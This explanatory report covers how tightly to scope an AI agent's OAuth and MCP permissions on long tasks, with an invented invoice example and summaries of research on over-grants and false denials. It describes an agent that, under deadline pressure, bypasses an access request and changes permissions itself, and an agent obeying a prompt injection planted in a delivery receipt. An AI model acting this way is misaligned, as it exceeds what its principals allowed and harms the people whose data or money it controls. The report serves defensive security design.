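# How tightly to limit an AI agent's permissions when it must re-authenticate during a task

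## How agents hold permissions and why a task stops for them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through other software, such as searching a mailbox, changing a record, or sending a payment. The services it uses hold private data or move money, so it needs permission from the person or organization it works for. How much access to give a program, and for how long, is an old question in computer security. It comes up again with agents because some of them work for hours, across several services, with nobody watching. Tight permissions limit the damage an error or an attack can do, but they also stop legitimate work partway through, sometimes for a moment and sometimes until a person returns.

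### From a user's consent to an agent's call

The crudest way to let a program act for someone is to give it that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, it gains much broader access than its job requires, and the user can cut it off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. OAuth 2.0 gives the program a separate credential instead.

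An agent gets access to a user's data through an authorization server, which issues credentials that the service holding the data accepts. The agent sends the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user logs in and consents to the access the agent has requested. The agent never sees the password. The authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that limits the agent to a set of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files or writing files. The token also has an expiry time. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the service validates it before answering.

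Access tokens often expire well before a long task ends. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (a companion to Hardt's document of the same main title, on how a program presents its token), give a sample in which the token lasts one hour. The sample also includes a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent can exchange for new access tokens without going back to the user. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server. As Hardt defines the exchange, a new access token has the same scopes as before or fewer, so renewal prolongs access without adding permissions the user didn't approve. The authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token.

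Many agents now reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP's permission system is based on OAuth. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires each service to reject any token not issued specifically for it, so an agent that uses four services normally holds four tokens. The agent also must not assume that it will receive refresh tokens.

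Authorization is optional in MCP. Tools that run on the agent's own machine and communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take their credentials from the local environment instead. A key in a configuration file may have been issued without a consent screen and may have no expiry date.

### An invented example: six hours of invoices

Suppose an accounts clerk has an agent reconcile a month of supplier invoices. This example and its figures are invented, and later sections use it again. The work takes 6 hours and 200 tool calls (each a request to a service), or one call every 108 seconds on average. The agent uses four services but needs to write to only two of them.

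| Service | What the agent does there | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Finds suppliers' messages and attachments | Read |
| Invoice store | Looks up invoices | Read |
| Ledger | Compares entries and records matches | Read and write |
| Payments | Checks past payments and enters those now due | Read and write |

If each of the four tokens lasts one hour, each expires five times before the work is done, requiring up to 20 renewals. The agent can use refresh tokens to renew access without the clerk noticing. Otherwise, any of these renewals could leave the agent idle until the clerk returns to log in.

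### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Least privilege means that a program holds only the permissions its current work needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard statement of this principle in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compared it to the military "need to know" rule. Under this principle, the invoice agent should not have permission to delete mail or alter a stored invoice, because its job requires neither.

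With an ordinary program, an administrator can in principle read the code, list the calls it makes, and grant exactly those. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain why this fails for agents. The user states a goal, and the agent works out the individual operations as it gathers information, so the plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority. Different routes to the same goal can also need different permissions. In their example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party.

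The invoice agent will have the same problem when an invoice matches nothing in the ledger. It might search the mailbox for a correction, check the invoice store for a duplicate, or look for the supplier's contract on a shared drive that nobody thought to include in its permissions. Whoever set those permissions that morning had to decide which calls to allow before knowing which ones the agent would need. Too short a list leaves the agent unable to continue, but a list that covers every conceivable route is no longer least privilege in any useful sense.

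Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on the subject, describe a different problem. A conventional application usually acts with the authority of the person who clicks the button. With an agent, four separate parties may be involved: the model that chose the action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the call. The service can check that the token is valid, but it has no direct way to check that the user would have wanted this particular call. Security engineers call the resulting failure the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

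An approval may also no longer hold by the time a delayed action runs. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message whose recipient's contact details change before it is sent. In the invoice example, the agent might schedule a payment to a supplier at ten o'clock, and the clerk might correct the supplier's bank details at noon, before the payment goes out.

Saltzer and Schroeder paired least privilege with a rule that the system must check every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply that rule to agents and argue that the system should decide on each action instead of granting broad trust at the start. This decision, called a policy check, happens before a call runs and can depend on details that a scope leaves out, such as the amount of a payment.

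### Four ways the work stops

An authorization interruption occurs when an agent cannot proceed until a person or system renews, widens or approves its access. Four kinds matter for long tasks, and two of them produce the same status code, the three-digit number that a web service returns with each response.

| Interruption | What the agent receives | What clears it | Can software clear it alone? |
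|---|---|---|---|
| Expired token | HTTP 401, `invalid_token` | A new access token | Yes, with a valid refresh token |
| Missing scope | HTTP 403, `insufficient_scope` | A token with additional scopes | Only if someone with authority has already agreed to those scopes |
| Login too old | HTTP 401, `insufficient_user_authentication` | A fresh login by the user | No |
| Approval required | Varies by system | A person's decision on the action | No |

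An expired token is the mildest of these. Jones and Hardt allow the program to request a new token and retry the call. When a refresh token makes this possible without a person, the step is called silent renewal. The `invalid_token` code also covers revoked tokens, so an agent whose renewal fails may have lost access because someone deliberately withdrew it. An agent that looks for another credential at that point is working against its owner.

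When a scope is missing, the token is valid but does not cover the call. Under MCP, the service should name the scopes the operation requires, and an agent acting for a user should then attempt step-up authorization, which means obtaining a token with additional scopes during a task. Whether this needs the user depends on what they have already approved. Hardt's framework allows an access token to carry fewer permissions than the user granted. A clerk could therefore consent to ledger writing at the start, the agent could use a read-only token for the first hour, and software could later fetch the wider token without asking the clerk again. If the clerk never consented to ledger writing, a refresh token cannot add that permission. Agents that act on their own behalf obtain tokens under an arrangement an administrator made beforehand, and they can fetch more scopes without a person only within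 the limits of that arrangement.

An agent cannot meet a demand for a recent login by renewing its token, because renewal does not change the recorded login time. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a refusal that a service can send when the token has the required scopes but the user's last login is too old or too weak. The service can state a maximum login age in seconds, and one of the paper's examples sets it at five. If the clerk logged in at 9:00 a.m. and the payments service requires a login within the past hour, it will refuse a payment at 2:00 p.m. even if the agent renewed its token at 1:58, because the login is five hours old.

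This refusal and an expired token both return the number 401, so an agent that reads only the number will renew its token, retry and be refused again. Whoever configures the agent should have it act on the error code. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, warns in *MCP* (2026) of a worse mistake, in which the agent treats the refusal as a missing scope and requests broader permissions. The agent would then be gaining power in response to a sign that the user might no longer be present. WorkOS has products to sell here, but its central observation is easy to confirm. The Model Context Protocol's list of standards omits Bertocci and Campbell's protocol, so an MCP service that requires a recent login has to build its own way of obtaining one.

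The remaining kind of interruption is a request for approval, which can occur even when the token is valid, the scopes suffice and the user has just logged in. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. The danger is that software can often submit this confirmation itself. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala observes that an approval record is worthless if the agent can press its own approve button. For riskier requests, he recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential kept on the user's device) or a biometric check. He also recommends that each confirmation cover only one request. However, people who see too many requests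 begin to approve them without reading.

### What tight permissions cost and what they prevent

These interruptions can harm the work in three ways. An agent may lack a permission it needs and either stop or finish the job badly without it. A correct permission may expire during the work, perhaps after the agent records a match in the ledger but before it enters the corresponding payment. Checks also take time, even when the call is allowed. If a policy check took a tenth of a second, 200 calls would add 20 seconds to the six hours. A single approval request that waited an hour for the clerk would add 180 times as much. These durations are assumptions, but human approval is so much slower than an automated check that an average delay per call would hide the difference.

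These drawbacks have to be weighed against three kinds of harm, the first of which is simple error. Vuppala describes a test in which his team's agent was supposed to file requests for access to a dashboard. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. This is one developer's anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it does show that a deadline can be enough to cause one.

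The second is planted instructions, or prompt injection. An attacker puts text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way to bypass authorization, because the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. The invoice agent reads mail from outside the company all day, so it is exposed from its first call.

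The third harm is theft. The tokens that Jones and Hardt describe are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. A thief does not need to fool the agent or know the clerk's password.

A narrow scope limits the damage from an agent's mistakes, planted instructions and stolen tokens. For example, a mail token that permits only reading can't be used to delete a message in any of these cases. Short lifetimes help mainly against theft, because they reduce the time a stolen access token works. They do little about an agent that goes wrong in its third hour, because silent renewal will have kept it supplied with fresh tokens.

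The two limits don't prevent all damage. The invoice agent needs permission to enter payments, and a scope that allows payments will usually allow a payment to any account. If the agent acts on a forged email saying that a supplier has changed banks, its payment request will carry a valid token with the correct scope, and nothing in the token will give the payments service a reason to refuse it. To stop the payment, the system must check the recipient against a policy or require a person's approval.

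## Measuring lost usefulness and unnecessary access

Before tightening or loosening an agent's permissions, an organization should measure how much work the current settings block and how much access they leave open. Surapani and colleagues found no agreed criteria for judging such settings and proposed six. An evaluation should measure the attacks prevented, the false denials, the burden on users and the added delay. It should also check that the settings work with the organization's existing identity systems and preserve the audit record.

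A false denial occurs when a system refuses a legitimate call that the user would have wanted. Surapani and colleagues stress measuring false denials because, by their account, most studies leave them out. Without that measure, a system that refuses every call gets a perfect score for stopping attacks, even though the agent can do nothing.

Compatibility and audit are better checked at the start than tracked with a running count. The system passes the audit check if it can trace every consequential call to a named person without anyone piecing the chain together by hand. A log that makes this possible will also supply most of the numbers below.

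### Measures of usefulness

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without help | Tasks the agent finishes correctly with nobody stepping in, divided by all tasks |
| False denials per call | Legitimate calls the system refuses, divided by all legitimate calls the agent attempts |
| Interruptions per task | Stops for renewal, wider access, a fresh login or approval, with a separate count for each |
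| Waiting time | From the moment the agent stops to the moment it has access again |
| Time to resume | From the return of access to the agent's first new piece of work |

Some tasks fail even when nothing restricts the agent, so the completion rate needs an unrestricted baseline, preferably on a test copy of the services. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran 97 harmless tasks with and without each of five permission systems. Without a permission system, the agents completed 77% to 92% of the tasks, depending on the model and setup, so blaming permissions for every failure would have overstated the usefulness lost to them.

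To count false denials, someone has to review the refusals and decide which calls were legitimate. Sharma and colleagues separate calls that are required to finish a task from calls that are reasonable but dispensable. Any refusal wastes one of the agent's steps, and it can also end the task if the call was required.

The number of refusals doesn't reliably predict the number of lost tasks, so both belong in the record. In the same tests, the system Permission Assistant allowed an average of 96% of the calls each task required, and completion fell by 11 percentage points. Progent, another system, allowed only 90%, but completion didn't fall. Sharma and colleagues point out that a single refusal can make a whole task fail if later steps depend on that call.

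Published false-denial rates also differ in what they count. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports the share of safe runs in which its guard intervened at least once. If every run makes 200 calls and one of them is falsely denied, the rate is 0.5% per call and 100% per run.

To measure interruptions, *Aegis OS* (2026) divides the number of approval prompts by the number of tool calls and also records the longest series of calls without a prompt. Four prompts in the invoice agent's 200 calls give a rate of 2% whether they all come at the start or are spread evenly through the day. If they come with the first four calls, the clerk can answer them and the agent can make the other 196 calls alone. If they are spread evenly, the agent needs the clerk about every 40 calls.

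*Aegis OS* assumes that each prompt takes a person five seconds, which leaves out the time before anyone sees the prompt. Evaluators should therefore measure waiting times from timestamps and report the longest wait beside the median. They should record the time to resume work separately, because an agent that regains access may still have to reread files or repeat a half-finished step.

### How small error rates compound

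Suppose a check wrongly refuses a legitimate call with probability q. One call gets through with probability 1 - q. If each refusal is independent of the others, all n calls in a task get through with probability (1 - q)^n, so the chance of at least one false denial is:

1 - (1 - q)^n

| False denials per call (q) | Chance of at least one in 50 calls | Chance of at least one in 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
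| 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 64% | 98% |

A check that correctly allows 99.5% of legitimate calls would interrupt nearly two-thirds of the six-hour invoice runs. To interrupt only 10% of runs, it could make no more than about one mistake in every 1,900 legitimate calls.

Rates near 0.5% occur in practice. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls and found a false positive rate of 0.4% for the full system and 8.5% for its first stage alone. At 0.4%, the formula gives a 55% chance of at least one false denial in 200 calls.

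That calculation may use the wrong n, however, because n should count only the calls that the 0.4% rate covers. Anthropic explains that simpler rules allow most actions before the classifier sees them. If the rate covers only calls that reach the classifier, and 60 of the invoice agent's 200 calls do, the chance falls to 21%.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Sharma and colleagues note that many permission systems write one policy for a whole task, so one error affects every call that depends on the faulty part of the policy. If the invoice agent's policy omits a folder, the agent may be refused once for every invoice in that folder.

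Clustering of this kind reduces the number of tasks affected by false denials, but not the average number of false denials per task, which is still n × q, or one for 200 calls at 0.5%. If each affected task has four false denials on average, 25% of tasks are affected, compared with 63% if denials are independent. Those tasks may be harder to rescue, because the agent keeps meeting the same obstacle.

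Research on agents' own mistakes shows that estimates can be far off when they assume steps fail independently. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of short task segments when it attempted them separately. If failures were independent, it would pass a chain of 20 segments about 35% of the time, but it did so 72.7% of the time. Part of the gap arose because the grading skipped some of the earlier checks in a chain. The rest is probably because a model that handles the early segments of a workflow tends to handle the later ones too.

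Failures can also make further failures more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference. The formula is still useful for an estimate before an agent has run. Once there are logs, directly counting the share of tasks with at least one false denial is better.

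### Weighting over-grants by severity

Sharma and colleagues weight each unneeded call by whether its effect can be undone and how far it reaches. A simple count of over-grants would give permission to read a calendar the same weight as permission to pay anyone.

| Unneeded call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible read or draft that affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible action that affects someone else | 3 |
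| Irreversible action that affects only the user | 9 |
| Irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

Their score is the share of unneeded test calls, by weight, that a permission system would allow. They send these calls directly to the system, whether or not an agent would have made them, so the score includes access that no mistake or attack has used yet.

They also tested a list that allowed each task only the tools it needed but didn't limit how the agent used them. This list left open 36% of the weighted unneeded access. A second list, built from the known solutions, also fixed details such as the recipient and the amount, and it left open 0.2%. A count of unnecessary scopes would miss excess access within a tool the task needs, such as the invoice agent's ability to pay any account.

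The weights are a matter of judgment. When Sharma and colleagues tried other weightings, the ranking of the systems stayed broadly the same, and equal weights changed it most. The order of the categories therefore matters more than the exact numbers. The scale understates the risk of reading confidential data, because it gives the lowest weight to all reads of the user's own data, even though a leak can't be undone. An organization that adopts the scale should raise the weight for sensitive reads.

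### Measuring how long access outlasts its need

Severity says nothing about time. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a measure called capability-step exposure, where a capability is a permission to perform a particular operation. At each step of a task, they count the permissions the agent could use but doesn't need for that step, and then add up the counts:

CSE = Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

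Here Aₜ is the set of permissions available just before step t, Pₜ is the smallest set the step needs, and the backslash means "except for". Each unnecessary permission adds one unit for every step at which it is available.

Their worked example compares three grant policies on a three-step task in which the agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message. Static Task Scope grants all three permissions at the start and keeps them. Monotonic On-Demand grants each permission when a step first needs it but never revokes it. Step Lease grants only what the current step needs and removes it when the step ends.

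| Grant policy | Unneeded while reading | Unneeded while configuring | Unneeded while messaging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static Task Scope | Configure, message | Read, message | Read, configure | 6 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | None | Read | Read, configure | 3 |
| Step Lease | None | None | None | 0 |

Half of the exposure under Static Task Scope comes from permissions the agent has not used yet, and half from permissions it has finished with. Granting permissions on demand removes the first half but leaves the second unchanged, because stale access lasts from a permission's last use until it is revoked, regardless of when it was granted.

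Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 scripted workflows in storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a fourth policy, Full Access, which gives the agent every permission in the relevant domain throughout the workflow. The table gives the average exposure per workflow. The figures for access before first use were obtained by subtraction.

| Grant policy | Total | Before first use | After last use | Never needed |
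|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | 117.33 | 13 | 13 | 91.33 |
| Static Task Scope | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The breakdown is more useful than the total because each kind of unnecessary access has a different remedy. Shortening the list of permissions removes access the task never needs, granting permissions later removes access held before the task needs it, and only expiry or revocation removes access that remains after the task has stopped needing it.

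The averages follow from how the scripts were designed and are not findings about agents. Every step needs exactly one new permission, so a workflow of T steps must score T(T - 1) under Static Task Scope and half that under Monotonic On-Demand. Workflows of four, five, six and seven steps score 6, 10, 15 and 21 under Monotonic On-Demand, which averages 13. The Full Access total depends on how many spare permissions the researchers put in each domain. The replay confirms that the software calculates the measure correctly.

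Step Lease's zero also depends on an oracle, meaning the researchers told the system in advance which permission each step needed. A real system would have to work this out, and a wrong guess could block legitimate work. The scripts also never need the same permission twice, but the invoice agent writes to the ledger repeatedly. A strict Step Lease would have to grant and remove that permission for every match.

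A live test used one small model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated mail workflow. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a delivery receipt that arrived after the reply contained a planted instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send it every time, and the message went out in all nine runs under the three policies that kept the permission to send. Step Lease had already removed that permission and blocked the message in all three of its runs. The model completed the legitimate steps in all 24 runs.

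This clearly shows how revocation can contain an attack, but it gives little evidence of how often it would. The three repeats under each policy produced the same sequence of actions, so they add almost no information about other models or tasks. The timing of the attack also favored Step Lease, because an instruction that arrived before the legitimate reply could have taken effect while the agent still had permission to send.

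Minutes are a better unit than steps for a long task because a two-second call and a call that waits an hour for approval each count as one step. Yu and colleagues define a second measure that multiplies the severity of each unneeded permission by the time it stays available. Suppose the invoice agent holds a calendar permission it never needs for all six hours, and holds a payments permission for five and a half hours before using it. With severity weights of 1 for the calendar permission and 27 for the payments permission, they score 6 and 148.5. Time alone would rank the calendar permission as slightly worse.

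Measurements of how long an agent has unnecessary access should include all the time it can obtain a permission it doesn't need, even if it would first have to renew an expired token. Yu and colleagues recommend using an agent's active tokens, policy settings, delegated credentials and cached sessions to work out what it can access.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests a measure that requires less judgment. "Authority-time" adds up all the access an agent holds above a small baseline, weighted by power and multiplied by time, whether or not the agent needs it. In the paper's simulated example, a coding agent holds read access for six minutes, adds write access for another six, and then releases both. This scores 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes. Those figures include added penalties for risky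 combinations and repeated requests; with only the basic weights of 1 for reading and 3 for writing, the scores are 30 and 80. Authority-time is easy to calculate from a log, but a long task will score higher than a short one even if the agent never holds more than it needs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A before-and-after comparison can miss a serious loss of usefulness if it covers too few tasks. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a set of guardrails on a coding agent and found that the agent completed 42% of legitimate work with them, down from 49%. The difference was not statistically significant, even with 300 runs under the guardrails, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so the result is compatible with a large loss or none.

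An evaluator would need about 790 independent runs under each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 49% to 42% at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same tasks under both settings can reduce that number, but few organizations will repeat a six-hour job hundreds of times.

Data on individual calls builds up faster. If a check made no false denials in 600 independent legitimate calls, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence that its false-denial rate was below 0.5%. Three invoice runs would supply 600 calls, but they would not be independent, because all the calls in a run depend on the same policy. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by using whole tasks as the unit when they estimate uncertainty. On that basis, three runs with no false denials are closer to three observations than to 600.

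## Choosing the first set of permissions

Someone has to choose an agent's first permissions before there are logs of what it uses. Four common ways to keep those permissions narrow are a ceiling based on the agent's role, a hand-written list of tools, a classifier that reads the task description, and limits on details such as the recipient or amount of a payment. An organization can combine several of these, since each can remove access that the others allow.

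### Role ceilings and hand-written rules

A role ceiling allows everything that people in a given job might need and blocks the rest. It is quick to set up because many organizations already assign employee access this way, but it leaves a lot open. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested role ceilings on an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and found that the departments' ceilings removed only 27.9% of the weighted access that an agent with all 15 permissions would have.

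Companies settled for assigning access by role because nobody had time to set up an employee's access separately for each task. Noyan argues that this reason doesn't apply to agents, whose tasks arrive as text that software can read.

A hand-written list of tools can be narrower than a role, and it suits recurring jobs, such as a monthly reconciliation. However, it doesn't limit how the agent uses each tool, a gap that Sharma, Lin and colleagues found in the tests described earlier.

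Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues (2025), also lets an administrator write rules about the details of a call. One example of such a rule, from *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is that no agent may email an outside domain without a manager's approval. The results depend on the quality of the rules. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote Progent policies for each type of task in three public benchmarks, and agents completed 76.3% of the tasks, compared with 79.4% with full access. The researchers attributed the drop to tasks that the policies didn't anticipate, but they were testing Progent as a competitor to their own system. In the tests by Sharma, Lin and colleagues, Progent didn't reduce completion.

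MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), calculates the first set of permissions from the scopes that services already offer. According to Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, MiniScope works out which scopes contain others. For example, a scope for reading and writing mail contains a scope for reading it. MiniScope then gives each scope a weight, uses an optimization method to find the set with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve it. This saves an administrator from comparing scopes by hand, but it needs a plan, which an agent often lacks at the start. It also can't set a limit that no scope expresses, such as a maximum payment.

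### Predicting permissions from the task description

Noyan's main experiment tested a classifier that reads a task description and predicts which of the 15 permissions the task needs. Noyan used 600 synthetic task prompts, each labeled with the minimum permissions it required. An independent expert relabeled the prompts and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the prompts and kept the other 100 for testing. Noyan then compared RoBERTa-large with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that received six worked examples instead of training.

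Both models give a confidence score for each permission, and the system grants the permission if the score passes a cutoff. Noyan tried six settings. Two used the same cutoff for every permission, and four used higher cutoffs for riskier ones.

In the table, a task is fully provisioned if it received every permission it needed. Residual risk is the average weight of the unneeded permissions granted to a task, where a high-risk permission has a weight of 3, a medium-risk one 2 and a low-risk one 1. The total weight of all 15 permissions is 31.

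| Cutoffs for high-, medium- and low-risk permissions | RoBERTa: fully provisioned | RoBERTa: residual risk | Haiku: fully provisioned | Haiku: residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 73% | 0.42 | 78% | 0.67 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 79% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.91 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 79% | 0.63 | 89% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 for all | 78% | 0.65 | 89% | 1.12 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 82% | 0.72 | 89% | 1.26 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 84% | 0.97 | 90% | 2.88 |

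Moving RoBERTa from its strictest setting to its loosest fully provisioned 11 more tasks in every 100 and more than doubled the residual risk. Haiku's last step also more than doubled the risk but gained only one task. Noyan recommends the second row for RoBERTa. That setting provisioned about as many tasks as a flat cutoff of 0.5, with less unneeded access, because it was strict about dangerous permissions and lenient about harmless ones. Someone choosing permissions by hand can follow the same rule when in doubt.

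Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use. Under-grants had to affect fewer than 10% of tasks, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting met the under-grant requirement. RoBERTa under-granted on at least 16% of tasks. Haiku's loosest setting under-granted on exactly 10%, and its precision was only 0.70.

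A test set of 100 tasks gives rough estimates. RoBERTa's recommended setting under-granted on 21% of tasks (95% confidence interval about 14% to 30%), so it clearly missed the target for under-grants. Haiku's rate was 11% (about 6% to 19%), so it might have met that target in a larger test. Haiku's precision at those settings was still below 0.85.

At the recommended setting, the classifier and the role ceiling together removed 84.4% of the weighted access. The classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the ceiling alone removed 27.9%. The ceiling's extra 0.2 points came from two tasks where it removed a permission the task needed, which raised under-grants from 21% to 23%.

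An agent with all 15 permissions is an easy baseline to beat. The role ceiling is closer to what companies use, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the access it allows. The reductions from both baselines include needed permissions that the system wrongly removed. By subtraction, the average task kept 4.85 of the original 31 units, and only about 0.53 of those were unneeded, so a better classifier could remove little more. The current classifier's more serious fault is that it withholds at least one needed permission in about one task in five.

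Some of the errors came from the list of permissions itself. The permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the residual risk because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the classifier. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of allowed cases raised the share of fully provisioned tasks from 79% to 82%. Most of the other under-grants were spread across many permissions, so no single rule could fix them.

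Noyan also tried banning dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. With the classifier in place, the bans never took effect. When Noyan applied them to the role ceilings instead, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. A ceiling usually contains both permissions in a pair even when the task needs only one, so the ban removed a permission the task would have used safely. Noyan suggests enforcing such bans when an agent tries to use the second permission, but did not test this.

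All 600 prompts were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker influences the description. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too many permissions in that case. The invoice agent's classifier should therefore read the clerk's instruction and nothing from the mailbox. The training and test prompts also came from the same six departments, so the classifier could perform worse in a department it wasn't trained on.

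### Limits on recipients and amounts

A classifier of this kind can decide whether the invoice agent may enter payments, but not whom it may pay. PAuth, the system that Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose, derives those details from the task. Their example is an instruction to pay a quarter of the user's Citi balance to Citi from a Chase account:

1. Each bank receives the task and uses its own language model to translate it into the calls it should expect. Chase expects one transfer to Citi, for the Citi balance divided by four.
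2. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs it, so the agent can't alter the figure.
3. Chase checks the agent's request against the expected call and the signed balance. It accepts a transfer of $100 to Citi and refuses $101, or $100 to anyone else.
4. If a call doesn't match, the user decides whether to allow it.

An ordinary scope can't do this, because nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can attach specific recipients and amounts to an access request, but each call would then need its own authorization.

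Sharma, Jiang and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which changed a detail, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition in the instruction. PAuth accepted all the tasks and blocked all the adversarial calls. An agent with every permission it needs can still do the work badly, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure completion. The researchers built the test set themselves, and even if its tasks were a fair sample of real ones, 100 acceptances would be compatible with PAuth refusing up to 3% of legitimate tasks.

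The larger obstacle is that PAuth assumes the instruction is unambiguous, the user reviews it carefully, and the language models at the services translate it correctly. A mistranslation should usually be harmless, because the service blocks unexpected calls and asks the user about them. The services also have to install the software, so a company can't impose PAuth on an outside payments provider.

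"Reconcile this month's invoices" would be too vague for PAuth. A better instruction would be to pay each matched invoice that is now due, in the amount shown in the ledger, to the account in the supplier's record. A company can get much of the same protection from an ordinary policy check that compares each payment with the ledger and the supplier's record.

### Testing permissions when there is no history

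Past use is an unreliable basis for choosing an agent's permissions, because records show what an agent used rather than what it needed, and a new agent has no records. Luo and colleagues designed PRISM to test what an agent needs. It runs the agent in a sandbox (a test environment that it can reset), takes away a tool, and checks whether the agent can still do the task.

In one example, an agent looks up failed software releases in deployment logs and files bug reports. With all 47 tools available, it ran terminal commands in 31% of its attempts, so a count of past calls would have marked the terminal as necessary. When PRISM removed the terminal, the success rate barely changed, because the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead. Removing the tool for reading those copies cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

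Testing every combination of tools would take too long, so PRISM uses 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to train a model that predicts whether a task will succeed with any given combination. It then groups similar tasks into a few roles, each with its own tools, and assigns each new task to a role based on its description. If the choice between two roles is uncertain, PRISM grants only the tools they share and prompts the user to confirm the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

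| Method | Tasks completed | Average tools available | Attacks leading to a high-risk action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 58.2% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 20.5% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 6.1% |

The last column covers 486 prompt-injection tests. Two older methods that infer roles from call records completed only 64.2% and 67.8% of tasks, partly because they discarded tools that agents rarely used but sometimes needed.

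The difference in completion between PRISM and full access was not statistically significant. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the tests used models released in 2024 and simulated services, whose responses vary less than those of real ones. A company with a test copy of its services can still use the method by hand on a short list of doubtful permissions, removing each one and rerunning the task.

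### Letting a model judge its own limits

Leading models can withhold access a task needs while granting access it doesn't, so there is a risk in letting the agent's model choose its own permissions, even though that would be simpler. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports this finding from AuthBench, the benchmark Yan and colleagues (2026) used to test how well models choose permissions before a task begins. (PAuth's test set has the same name but is unrelated.) Telling such a model to be stricter may reduce unneeded access but cause it to withhold more of the access the task needs.

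*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found both errors in a related test. Ten models received a request, a list of tools, and a document describing how to do that kind of work and what limits applied. Across 1,543 requests, the models chose at least one tool outside the correct set 44% to 61% of the time. Subtracting the other outcomes leaves another 17% to 29% of cases in which they chose too few tools. The paper's headline failure rate omits those cases, so its claim that models always fail by choosing too much privilege is too strong.

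The design of the test also made over-grants more likely. The models weren't told to keep permissions to a minimum, and many requests were written to make a broad tool tempting. Any tool outside the correct set counted as excessive, even if it was no more powerful than the right one. Failure rates ranged from 4.5% to 50.9% on straightforward requests, and from 75% to 98% when the broader tool required fewer details from the model.

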